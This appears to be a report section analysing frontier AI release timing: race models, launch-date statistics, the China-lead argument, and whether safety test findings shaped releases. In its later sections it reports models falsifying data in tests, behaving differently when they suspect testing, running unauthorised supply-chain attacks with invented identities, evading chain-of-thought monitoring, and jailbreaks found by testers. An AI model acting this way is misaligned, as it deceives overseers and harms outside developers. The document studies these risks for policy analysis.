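The model above represents a rival only by the weekly cost of delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) treats rivals as players who make their own choices. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and decides how much of its effort to put into safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The less effort the winner put into safety, the more likely a disaster is.

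In this model, danger can rise when more teams join and when each team minds more about a rival winning. It also rises when teams know where they stand relative to each other. A team that knows it is slightly behind can overtake by cutting just enough safety, and the leading team, knowing this, cuts its own. If that is right, a public ranking of the best models could make a race more dangerous. But the paper covers a single race with one winner, while AI companies release models several times a year and can lose one round and still win the next.

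*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models two companies that each choose when to release an AI system. The systems improve over time, with diminishing returns, but the first company to launch takes a larger share of the market. Each company therefore weighs a better product against the risk that its rival will launch first. In the main example, the first to launch gets 70 percent of the market. A company without a rival would launch at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, and the best date for society would be 2.64. Competition brings the launch forward to 0.38, when the product has reached about a third of its possible quality.

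Nearly 90 percent of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from the race, and the rest comes from the company's indifference to harm, though these proportions depend on the chosen numbers. A company can launch too early because it ignores the damage it might do to others, or because it fears losing customers to a competitor. Making the company pay for damage deals with the first cause but leaves much of the second in place. In Qi's example, a tax equal to the harm moves the launch only from 0.38 to 0.78, while a minimum quality standard can move it to 2.64.

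Qi finds that a compulsory waiting period can backfire. Suppose a regulator requires companies to wait 0.19 units of time between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and forbids changes in the meantime. Each company still wants to launch at time 0.38, so it declares its model finished at 0.19. The public gets the model on the same day as before, but at about 17 percent of its possible quality instead of 32 percent.

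The result depends on the ban on changes, as Qi acknowledges. If developers may keep improving a model while they wait, the delay makes it better. In the invented stopping model, a rule requiring eight weeks of testing would cut the risk at release from 2.5 percent to 1 percent for the company that would otherwise have stopped after 3.5 weeks. Companies have used recent safety delays to strengthen protections, which is much closer to improving a model during the wait than to leaving it unchanged, as Qi assumes. A regulator could avoid the problem by starting the required delay when testers get access and letting engineers fix the flaws testers find.

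Another weakness is the assumption that a better model is safer. Extra months of development before launch can make a chatbot more accurate but also better at breaking into computer networks. More development could increase harms of that kind, and only work on safeguards would reliably reduce them.

Qi also predicts that rivals will launch almost simultaneously, but the paper's own payoffs don't support this. A company that launches alongside its rival at 0.38 gets half the market with a poor product and earns about 0.15. If it waits until 2.40 instead, it gets only 30 percent of the market but has a much better product and earns about 0.21. Taken literally, these payoffs imply an early leader and a late follower, so whether launches cluster is a poor test of the theory.

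### Launches that rivals hurried along

On a few occasions, a rival seems to have changed a company's plans. The earliest well-known case is the launch of ChatGPT. In February 2023 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had told staff in mid-November 2022 to get a chatbot out quickly, because they worried competitors would release one first. OpenAI updated an existing system and launched it about two weeks later, on 30 November.

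The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up its reviews. Google replied that it was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft presented a rival product built on OpenAI's technology. Competition apparently affected how much risk Google would accept as well as its timing.

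OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most direct admission in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on important tests at a fraction of the cost. Altman called it impressive and wrote publicly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3‑mini on 31 January, but it had already said in December that the model would come out around the end of January. Altman's remark therefore shows that he was willing to move release dates in response to a rival, but not that he moved this one.

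Ten months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. According to Qi, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 and moved staff from other planned products to the competitive response. Qi also reports, citing unnamed industry sources, that managers overruled employees who had asked for a delay. OpenAI released GPT‑5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and four weeks after its own GPT‑5.1. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week.

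Simo's answer and the industry sources could both be right. The code red might have brought the whole project forward by a month without affecting the choice between one Thursday and the next, and her denial covers only the choice of Thursday. Settling whether the code red sped up the project would require the launch plan from before 18 November and the employees' reasons for wanting more time, which may have concerned the product's quality more than its safety. Whether companies have cut testing short to release sooner is a separate question.

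The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic said that its call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, and that Opus 5.5 was not one of them. According to Dagens PS, Reuters described the model as an answer to the success of GPT‑6 Astra. That description shows how the model fits the market, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had planned a later release.

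All of these stories became public because somebody talked or an executive chose to mention a competitor. Companies have little reason to announce that a rival hurried them, so the true number of rushed releases is probably higher. But journalists tend to describe any two launches in the same month as a race.

### Do launches coincide more often than chance would produce?

Release dates can offer evidence of whether companies react to each other that doesn't rely on anyone's account. If companies often time launches to answer or upstage each other, rivals' launches should fall close together more often than they would by chance. Some will fall close together even if companies don't react to each other. If two companies each launched 20 models a year on random days, there would be 400 possible pairs of launches, one from each company. Each pair would have a 5 in 365 chance of falling within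 two days of each other (the same day or up to two days on either side), so about five pairs a year would do so by chance.

Epoch AI's table of models gives dates for 14 launches by five American companies between 1 January and 16 June 2026. Versions released on the same day count as one launch.

| Company | Launch dates in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 February, 17 February, 16 April, 28 May, 9 June |
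| OpenAI | 5 February, 5 March, 17 March, 23 April |
| Google | 19 February, 2 April, 19 May |
| Meta | 8 April |
| xAI | 17 April |

Three times, rival companies released models within two days of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two days after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta the day after Claude Opus 4.7.

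The 14 launches make 72 pairs between different companies, and in three of those pairs the launches were within two days of each other. If each launch had fallen on a random day in those 167 days, the expected number would be about 2.1. But twelve of the 14 launches were on a Tuesday or a Thursday, and none was at a weekend. If the companies kept to that mix of weekdays and otherwise chose their weeks at random, the expected number would be 2.9.

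So the release dates for the first half of 2026 show no sign that these companies aimed for each other's launch days. This many launches should produce a few close pairs by chance, such as the same-day launch in February. But the sample is small and doesn't include every product. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.9 coincidences, and it would have taken seven to give a result that chance produces less than one time in twenty, so two or three launches timed to upstage a rival could easily go unnoticed.

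Qi points to November 2025 as the most striking confirmation of clustering, with four frontier models released "within six days". But three of the releases alone span a week, with Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. GPT‑5.1 came out on the 13th, by Epoch AI's dating. Four launches in twelve days is still a lot, but any year looks clustered if you pick its busiest fortnight after seeing the dates. A fair test would fix the window and the list of companies first.

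Even if launches clearly coincided more often than chance would predict, there would be several possible causes. Companies buy chips from the same suppliers and may finish training in the same season. They avoid the last weeks of December, and some save announcements for annual conferences. These factors bring launches together even when no company is reacting to a rival. Competition can also spread launches out, if a company waits a week to avoid sharing the headlines. And if a company holds back a finished model until its rival launches, the dates coincide because competition delayed the release.

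The most serious limit is that a two-day window detects only last-minute timing. If OpenAI moves a launch from June to April because it expects a strong Google model in May, the count does not change. In most of the documented cases, a company changed its priorities or schedule weeks ahead in response to a rival. Public launch dates show almost no trace of such changes because they don't include the original planned date.

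### Would a delay hand the lead to China?

American companies and officials also often say that waiting would let Chinese developers catch up. Part of this is ordinary commercial pressure. According to Yeni Şafak, the Chinese company Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers were apparently using the cheaper models for low-value work and paying Anthropic for the rest.

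The larger worry is about national power. Amodei argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if American companies stopped. His argument is about development, but a company can postpone a launch while its researchers keep building. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined this case separately in December 2026 and concluded that longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it.

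The argument that competition sets release dates starts with how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones closely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and the think tank IFP estimates that, on past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, since later developers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have shown to work.

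Distillation requires access to the stronger model. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older, which would slow their progress. So the gap between what the two sides have built might stay about the same.

The visible gap, by contrast, would shrink, at least at first, because customers can buy only what is on sale. If the best American model available were suddenly six months older, a Chinese model seven months behind the frontier would look only one month behind. An executive who watches sales would see the lead nearly vanish, but an official who cares about each country's most capable system would see little change. A delay can therefore hurt a company's revenue without reducing the national lead, so an argument about China does not automatically justify a company's rush to release.

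The estimate is uncertain, partly because evidence on distillation is scarce and American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such defences hold, Chinese developers would learn less from each release, so the American lead would be larger, but delaying a release would do little to extend it. Chinese developers can also get ideas without any release, through spies, published research and conversations between engineers.

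The estimate is weakest where a company's lost sales could also harm the national interest. Anthropic and its American rivals pay for chips and data centres partly out of sales, so a delay that costs enough revenue could eventually slow development too. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese developers. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to change what Anthropic can build, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. A six-month delay for every new model would strain a company's finances much more, especially if it earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

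## When have releases gone ahead without waiting for risk findings?

A company that would lose out by waiting can keep its safety testers, thresholds and system cards while launching models on a schedule that no test result is likely to change. Its staff still find risks, but the findings no longer affect whether, when, to whom or with which safeguards the company releases a model.

### Decoupling without bad faith

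Sociologists described this pattern long before frontier AI. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them. Having a procedure brings trust and money and protects against accusations of negligence, even if it does not improve the work. But following it strictly can get in the way of the work. Many organisations therefore keep the procedure officially but do not follow it closely in their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

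The theory predicts decoupling mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. For example, a school can count its graduates more easily than it can measure what they learned. Frontier models fit this description only in part, because customers soon notice whether a model writes good code but cannot easily tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. On this theory, an AI company would track its sales and product quality closely and pay less attention to whether its safety procedure works.

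This can happen even when everyone acts honestly. Suppose managers set a launch date and give the safety team a week for its tests. The testers assume that managers would postpone the launch over any worrying result, so they work hard and report that they found nothing alarming. The managers assume that the testers would have protested if a week was too short, so they take the report as approval. The board sees a completed procedure, but a flaw that takes three weeks to find could not have delayed the launch. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations depend on this kind of mutual trust, and called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

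Their theory fits AI companies only partly. It predicts that decoupled organisations will avoid outside scrutiny, yet OpenAI and Anthropic invite outside testers and publish some unflattering results. Doing so might earn trust, but it also gives critics material that a company with a purely ceremonial procedure would prefer to keep private. The theory explains how decoupling could happen, but finding out whether it did requires looking at the record of particular launches.

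A risk finding can fail to affect a release in five ways:

- The finding comes after the launch.
- Testers have too little time to find much.
- Testers examine a different version from the one the company releases.
- The company changes the threshold so that the finding no longer crosses it.
- The finding comes in time, but the company would have made the same release whatever the result.

### Findings after launch

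Former members of OpenAI's board say that in 2022 Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models, tested an early version of GPT‑4 with some Bing users in India before its safety review. The two companies had a joint safety board for reviewing such releases, and it had not approved the test. The former members say OpenAI's board learned of this from an employee rather than from Altman. When the New York Times reported the test in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT‑4, but later confirmed that it had.

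The trial was a limited release, months before GPT‑4 became generally available. It shows that the companies could skip a required review, but not that the review would have found a danger. OpenAI's current procedure requires a safety review before each stage of a model's life cycle. That would rule out such a trial if staff followed it, but the old procedure also ruled it out and did not prevent it.

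In July 2025, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two previously unknown weaknesses in it. ChatGPT Agent can use a web browser on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the experts had early access, which helped them understand how the product worked, and later attacked the released system. The weaknesses seemed useless to an attacker at first, but the experts combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

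OpenAI presents this as a success for cooperation with government testers, and the testers found the weaknesses before any known attacker did. Testing a product after release is good practice because some flaws appear only in the complete system. The case would count as decoupling if CAISI could have found the flaws before launch with fuller access and OpenAI had declined to wait, but OpenAI's account does not establish that.

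Some findings come late because the test did not exist earlier. A company can wait for existing tests, but it would never release anything if it also waited for every future one. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra had solved its hardest hacking exercise, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT‑6 Astra almost three months before that. AISI expected the exercise to last much longer, but GPT‑6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. If AISI finished building the exercise only in the autumn, it could not have run it on GPT‑6 Astra in August, before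 the release.

### Late reports and late tests

OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and published its risk findings later, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August. OpenAI and its critics agree that staff ran the main dangerous-capability tests before the launch, but disagree about whether one week was enough time for them.

Companies have ordinary reasons to publish test results some time after testing ends. Staff have to write up the results, lawyers have to read them, and security staff have to remove details that would help an attacker. This delay doesn't change what the company knew when it decided to release the model.

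The card does show that some testing continued after launch. More than 100 outside testers worked on versions of GPT‑4o from early March until late June, and outsiders were still testing developers' access to the model for OpenAI when it wrote the card. But OpenAI had held back some of GPT‑4o's multimedia features at launch to continue its safety work, so some of the June testing may have come before the release of the features it covered.

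Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, the company's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had not published a card because the release was experimental. Paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, so the release was not a limited one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of how companies report chemical and biological tests, counted Google's documentation among the most detailed published that spring, along with the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

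xAI left a longer gap. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. xAI published a model card in late August. For about six weeks, outsiders had only Hendrycks's word that the tests existed, and no way to learn the results.

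So neither case proves that a company released a model before assessing it. Late publication still means that customers use the model before anyone outside the company can check the tests, and that the company can decide how to describe a weak result after seeing how the launch went. It is also weak evidence about how the company made the release decision, because a company that has not assembled its findings for the public by launch day may not have assembled them for its executives either. Google and xAI had both improved by November 2025, when Google published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro and xAI published one with Grok 4.1.

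### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a short testing window is GPT‑4o, which The Washington Post investigated in 2024. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three unnamed people familiar with the matter said that leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

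A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who spoke anonymously as a company representative, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He said that was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

The two sides therefore agree on how long the tests lasted and that there was a fixed launch date. The claims about pressure come from unnamed staff, though two former employees made similar complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Neither statement establishes what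 happened during the week of the GPT‑4o tests.

According to the representative, OpenAI had prepared for the short window. Staff held practice runs in the weeks before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risk results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to analyse them. In April the representative and senior executives agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested.

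Under the plan, a bad test result would have led OpenAI to launch a different version, possibly on the same day. If OpenAI would really have followed the plan, the risk assessment determined which model the public received but had almost no influence on when. That is better than a test with no consequences, but the plan could work only if the testers recognised a problem within the week.

Many employees expected GPT‑4o to pass, and the Washington Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed. That outcome is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because a company can rush the tests of a safe model without consequences. The representative said that the company was rethinking its approach, and Held promised more time in future.

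### Days for o3 and for outside testers in 2026

In April 2025, a year after the GPT‑4o launch, people who tested models for OpenAI again complained of too little time. Staff and outside groups had only days to test o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. GPT‑4, by contrast, had been tested for six months. The people involved said testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI was rushing to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

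The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarizes it. Eight sources are much stronger evidence than one, but no published schedule confirms their account. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts can be true, because a computer can repeat a known test overnight, but automation helps much less with thinking of new ways a model might fail.

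The comparison with GPT‑4 probably also exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent part of those six months improving the model, whereas "days" describes how long particular testers had with o3. A more useful comparison would give, for each model, the number of days between the first complete version and the launch, and how many of those days each group of testers had.

By July 2026, outside testers across the industry were reporting shorter testing periods, with some cut from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several teams often had to share one connection to the model and reached its usage limit before they could run large tests. Harder tests were also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said one planned test of hacking ability would require secret software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market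 where governments also bid.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the research organisation METR, told Axios that much of this happens because the work is voluntary. Companies do not have to let anyone in, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This also makes praise from testers harder to interpret. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tested the model, thanks OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it allowed. The thanks may be fully deserved, and they are evidence against the idea that every tester gets less access each year. But a company that depends on OpenAI for access to the next model has little reason to complain in public.

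Apollo Research, one of the groups that tested Astra, looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. It had three days in total, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For two of those days it could run the model at high volume and read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

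The 10,000 runs show why the number of days is an incomplete measure of access. If a model misbehaves in 0.4 percent of runs, a tester whose usage cap allows 100 runs has about a one in three chance of seeing the behaviour. With 500 runs, the chance is about 87 percent. A tester who sees nothing in 100 runs can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 percent, which could still mean many incidents in a product with millions of users. Because its access was fast, Apollo could do much better than this in two days.

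At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. A model may behave well in what looks like a test and differently in real use, and running the same test another 10,000 times would not reveal the difference. Designing a more convincing test takes people and time. Apollo concluded that, because of this test awareness and the short window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI published that conclusion, so the executives who released Astra could have known that this part of the evidence was weak.

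Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. Earlier access would also help with the release decision, because a tester who starts two months before launch can delay the launch by reporting a problem and doesn't have to ask for a later date just to run the test.

### When the tested version is not the released one

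AISI tested the safeguards of GPT‑5.5 before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, which works for a whole class of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, and that other outside testers confirmed the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public does not know whether the safeguards work.

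In this case, the difference between the two versions is partly a sign that testing worked, because repairing a flaw that testers found means releasing a different version from the one they tested. A rule that companies may release only the exact version they tested would forbid such repairs unless it also required a second test. OpenAI had others test the repaired version, but not the people who had broken the first one. They also had the least reason to accept a repair that blocked only their particular method.

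In December, AISI's hacking results for GPT‑6.2 Astra became public two weeks after the model's release. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections, including an additional security check for people who want wider access, TRT Haber reports. The test was meant to measure what the model could do with its protections off. The results are still relevant to the public version because they show how much harm the protections have to prevent, but they don't show how well the protections work.

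OpenAI's reply therefore addresses the worry that ordinary customers can use everything AISI measured, but not the worry that someone might get around the stricter protections. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models had become easier to jailbreak in some tests, and that it responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests. The public version was different because OpenAI acted on a finding. Small late changes are more worrying when they have nothing to do with safety, such as making a model faster or more persistent after testing. There is no public record of such a change for these launches.

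### Thresholds that move

A company can also change its rules so that a finding no longer matters. If a model scores "high" on a danger and only "medium" models may go on sale, the company can raise the threshold for "high" or stop measuring the danger. In April 2025, OpenAI removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the risks its framework treats as critical (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said it would deal with those dangers through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

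There is no public evidence that o3 or any other model had failed the old test, though the timing invites suspicion because OpenAI released o3 the day after the change. In the scorecards it published before the change, OpenAI had rated its models no higher than medium for persuasion, which the old rule allowed. A company might remove a limit because a model was approaching it, or because it had honestly concluded that it could learn little about real elections from a laboratory test of persuasion.

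Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its definition of automated AI research raises the same difficulty. The company revised the definition while its models were doing more and more of its research. That is a reason to watch the definition closely, but it is also when the company would naturally notice that the old wording was unclear, because nobody can properly test a definition until a model comes close to meeting it.

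No public record shows a company changing a threshold because a particular model had crossed it. Proving this would require an internal result from before the change, measured against the old wording. Outsiders normally see only the new rule and a model that complies with it. The lack of a documented case is therefore weaker evidence that this hasn't happened than it would be for short testing windows, which testers experience and can describe.

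### What OpenAI knew about Astra on launch day

OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, 25 days later, AISI published an evaluation in which the model carried out unauthorised attacks. Judging by the dates alone, the finding appears to have come too late to affect the start of the release.

OpenAI had the main result of AISI's testing when it released GPT-6 Astra. The system card published on launch day contains a summary of AISI's findings. OpenAI has since revised the card, but its list of changes does not record those findings as a later addition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also reports that AISI tested the model before its public release.

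AISI had tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the computer systems, so nothing real was at risk. In some runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software projects that other people rely on. It wrote malicious code for these projects and invented false identities to deceive their developers. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply.

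The two publications do not contain the same figures.

| | OpenAI's card, 3 September | AISI's results, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, main exercise | Unauthorised behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access | A complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs |
| Astra, clearer instructions | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | Occasional complete attacks |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | No figure in the summary | 6.3% of runs |
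| GPT‑5.5 | No figure in the summary | None |

The percentages for Astra may differ because AISI changed the exercise or ran more of it in between. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the card. The comparison with GPT‑5.6 Sol matters more. OpenAI wrote that its tests showed Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It said this made it confident in releasing Astra, even though the model's chain of thought had become a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's exercise. It is unclear whether OpenAI had that comparison by 3 September.

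Both results could be correct. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and found 34 serious warnings for Astra against 73 for Sol. Those tasks were everyday work, while AISI chose difficult hacking tasks that encourage a model to look for a way around the rules. Socket, which sells software security, accepts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but argues that they do not show it will respect limits everywhere. Skill may account for part of AISI's result, because a weaker model that attempts the same attack is less likely to complete it. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity of all kinds more often than the older models.

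AISI listed the main limits of its work. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and might have been more careful with real targets. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. AISI still thought it possible that the model would attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

AISI's finding may not have changed the launch. OpenAI was willing to delay Astra over some findings, and had already done so in August because of the model's hacking ability. It launched Astra with a new system that watches for unauthorised behaviour whenever customers let the model use software tools. This protects against roughly what AISI found, but OpenAI attributes it to its experience of using Astra internally and may well have planned it before AISI reported. If so, the launch would have looked the same without AISI's result. OpenAI may have judged its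 existing protections sufficient, or the result may have come too late to change the plan. An internal record, written before AISI reported, of the attack rate at which OpenAI would have held Astra back would distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI's findings on monitoring may be a better example of a warning that came in time but did not stop a release. In September the company wrote that if models kept getting harder to monitor, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. About eleven weeks later it released GPT‑6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports from the new card that the model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and it had said in September that it was looking for the cause and for other ways to monitor its models, but Mowshowitz sees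 no plan to fix the problem. The September warning did not include a level of evasion at which OpenAI would stop releasing models, so the worse result in November did not break any rule.

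## When have risk findings delayed or stopped a release?

OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra in November 2026 despite its earlier warning about monitoring. About seven weeks earlier, it had withheld GPT‑6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Decisions like this to withhold a model are the best evidence that risk assessments can determine release dates. These cases differ widely in what the company found, how much it gave up by waiting, and whether anyone else can confirm its account.

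### Two early delays

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid starting a dangerous race between developers. It opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023. Safety frameworks did not exist yet, so no written rule required the wait. Anthropic's concern about starting a race mattered much less once ChatGPT had started one.

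OpenAI finished training GPT‑4 in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and improving it before releasing it on the same day as Claude. Outside experts helped by trying to get harmful answers from the model. Much of this work also made GPT‑4 more useful to customers, so it is hard to tell how long safety work alone delayed the release. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay.

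### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave this as its reason for not releasing the model widely, according to *Ντάριο Αμοντέι* (2026), an article in the Greek daily ΤΑ ΝΕΑ. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of American banks. The officials evidently took the finding seriously, though they may have relied on Anthropic's description of the model.

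In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. It kept selling weaker models to other customers and launched Claude Opus 4.7 that month. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in ability to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, against 45.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The difference is a rough measure of how much weaker the publicly available models had been than Mythos Preview.

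In October, Amodei replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). One was holding back the Mythos models. Anthropic had such models in February but waited until June to release them, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. A Chinese report on the exchange, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), notes that he put no figure on the lost revenue or on the risk avoided.

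The finding likely delayed general release by between two and three and a half months. Press reports say four months, which is probably too long. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 15 weeks before the release of Fable 5, but a new model always needs some testing before it goes on sale. If Anthropic would otherwise have opened the model to everyone when it admitted the partners in April, the delay was about two months.

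Because Anthropic's framework did not require the restriction, the case gives outsiders little basis for predicting what its executives would do next time.

Some restrictions remained after the delay. On 9 June Anthropic also introduced Mythos 5, a version of Fable without the strict biology and hacking safeguards, and offered it only to selected partners. Biology requests that Fable's filters flag as potentially dangerous go to a weaker model. Amodei acknowledged that the filters also block many legitimate researchers. In August Anthropic changed the filters, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests.

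### Four weeks in August

OpenAI's delay of GPT‑6 Astra shows the clearest link between a risk finding and a written rule. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required.

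OpenAI was already dealing with its model's break-in at Hugging Face, which it had disclosed on 21 July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The announcement cited both the break-in and the finding about Astra. In September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in. Part of the delay may therefore have resulted from an accident rather than a planned test.

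The hacking finding could have delayed the launch by at most four weeks, because OpenAI reached it on 6 August and began the rollout on 3 September. The break-in and the hacking finding together could have delayed it by a little over six weeks, counting from the disclosure of the break-in. Either figure could be too high, because OpenAI may never have planned to launch in early August. OpenAI also kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra and probably did not affect the September date.

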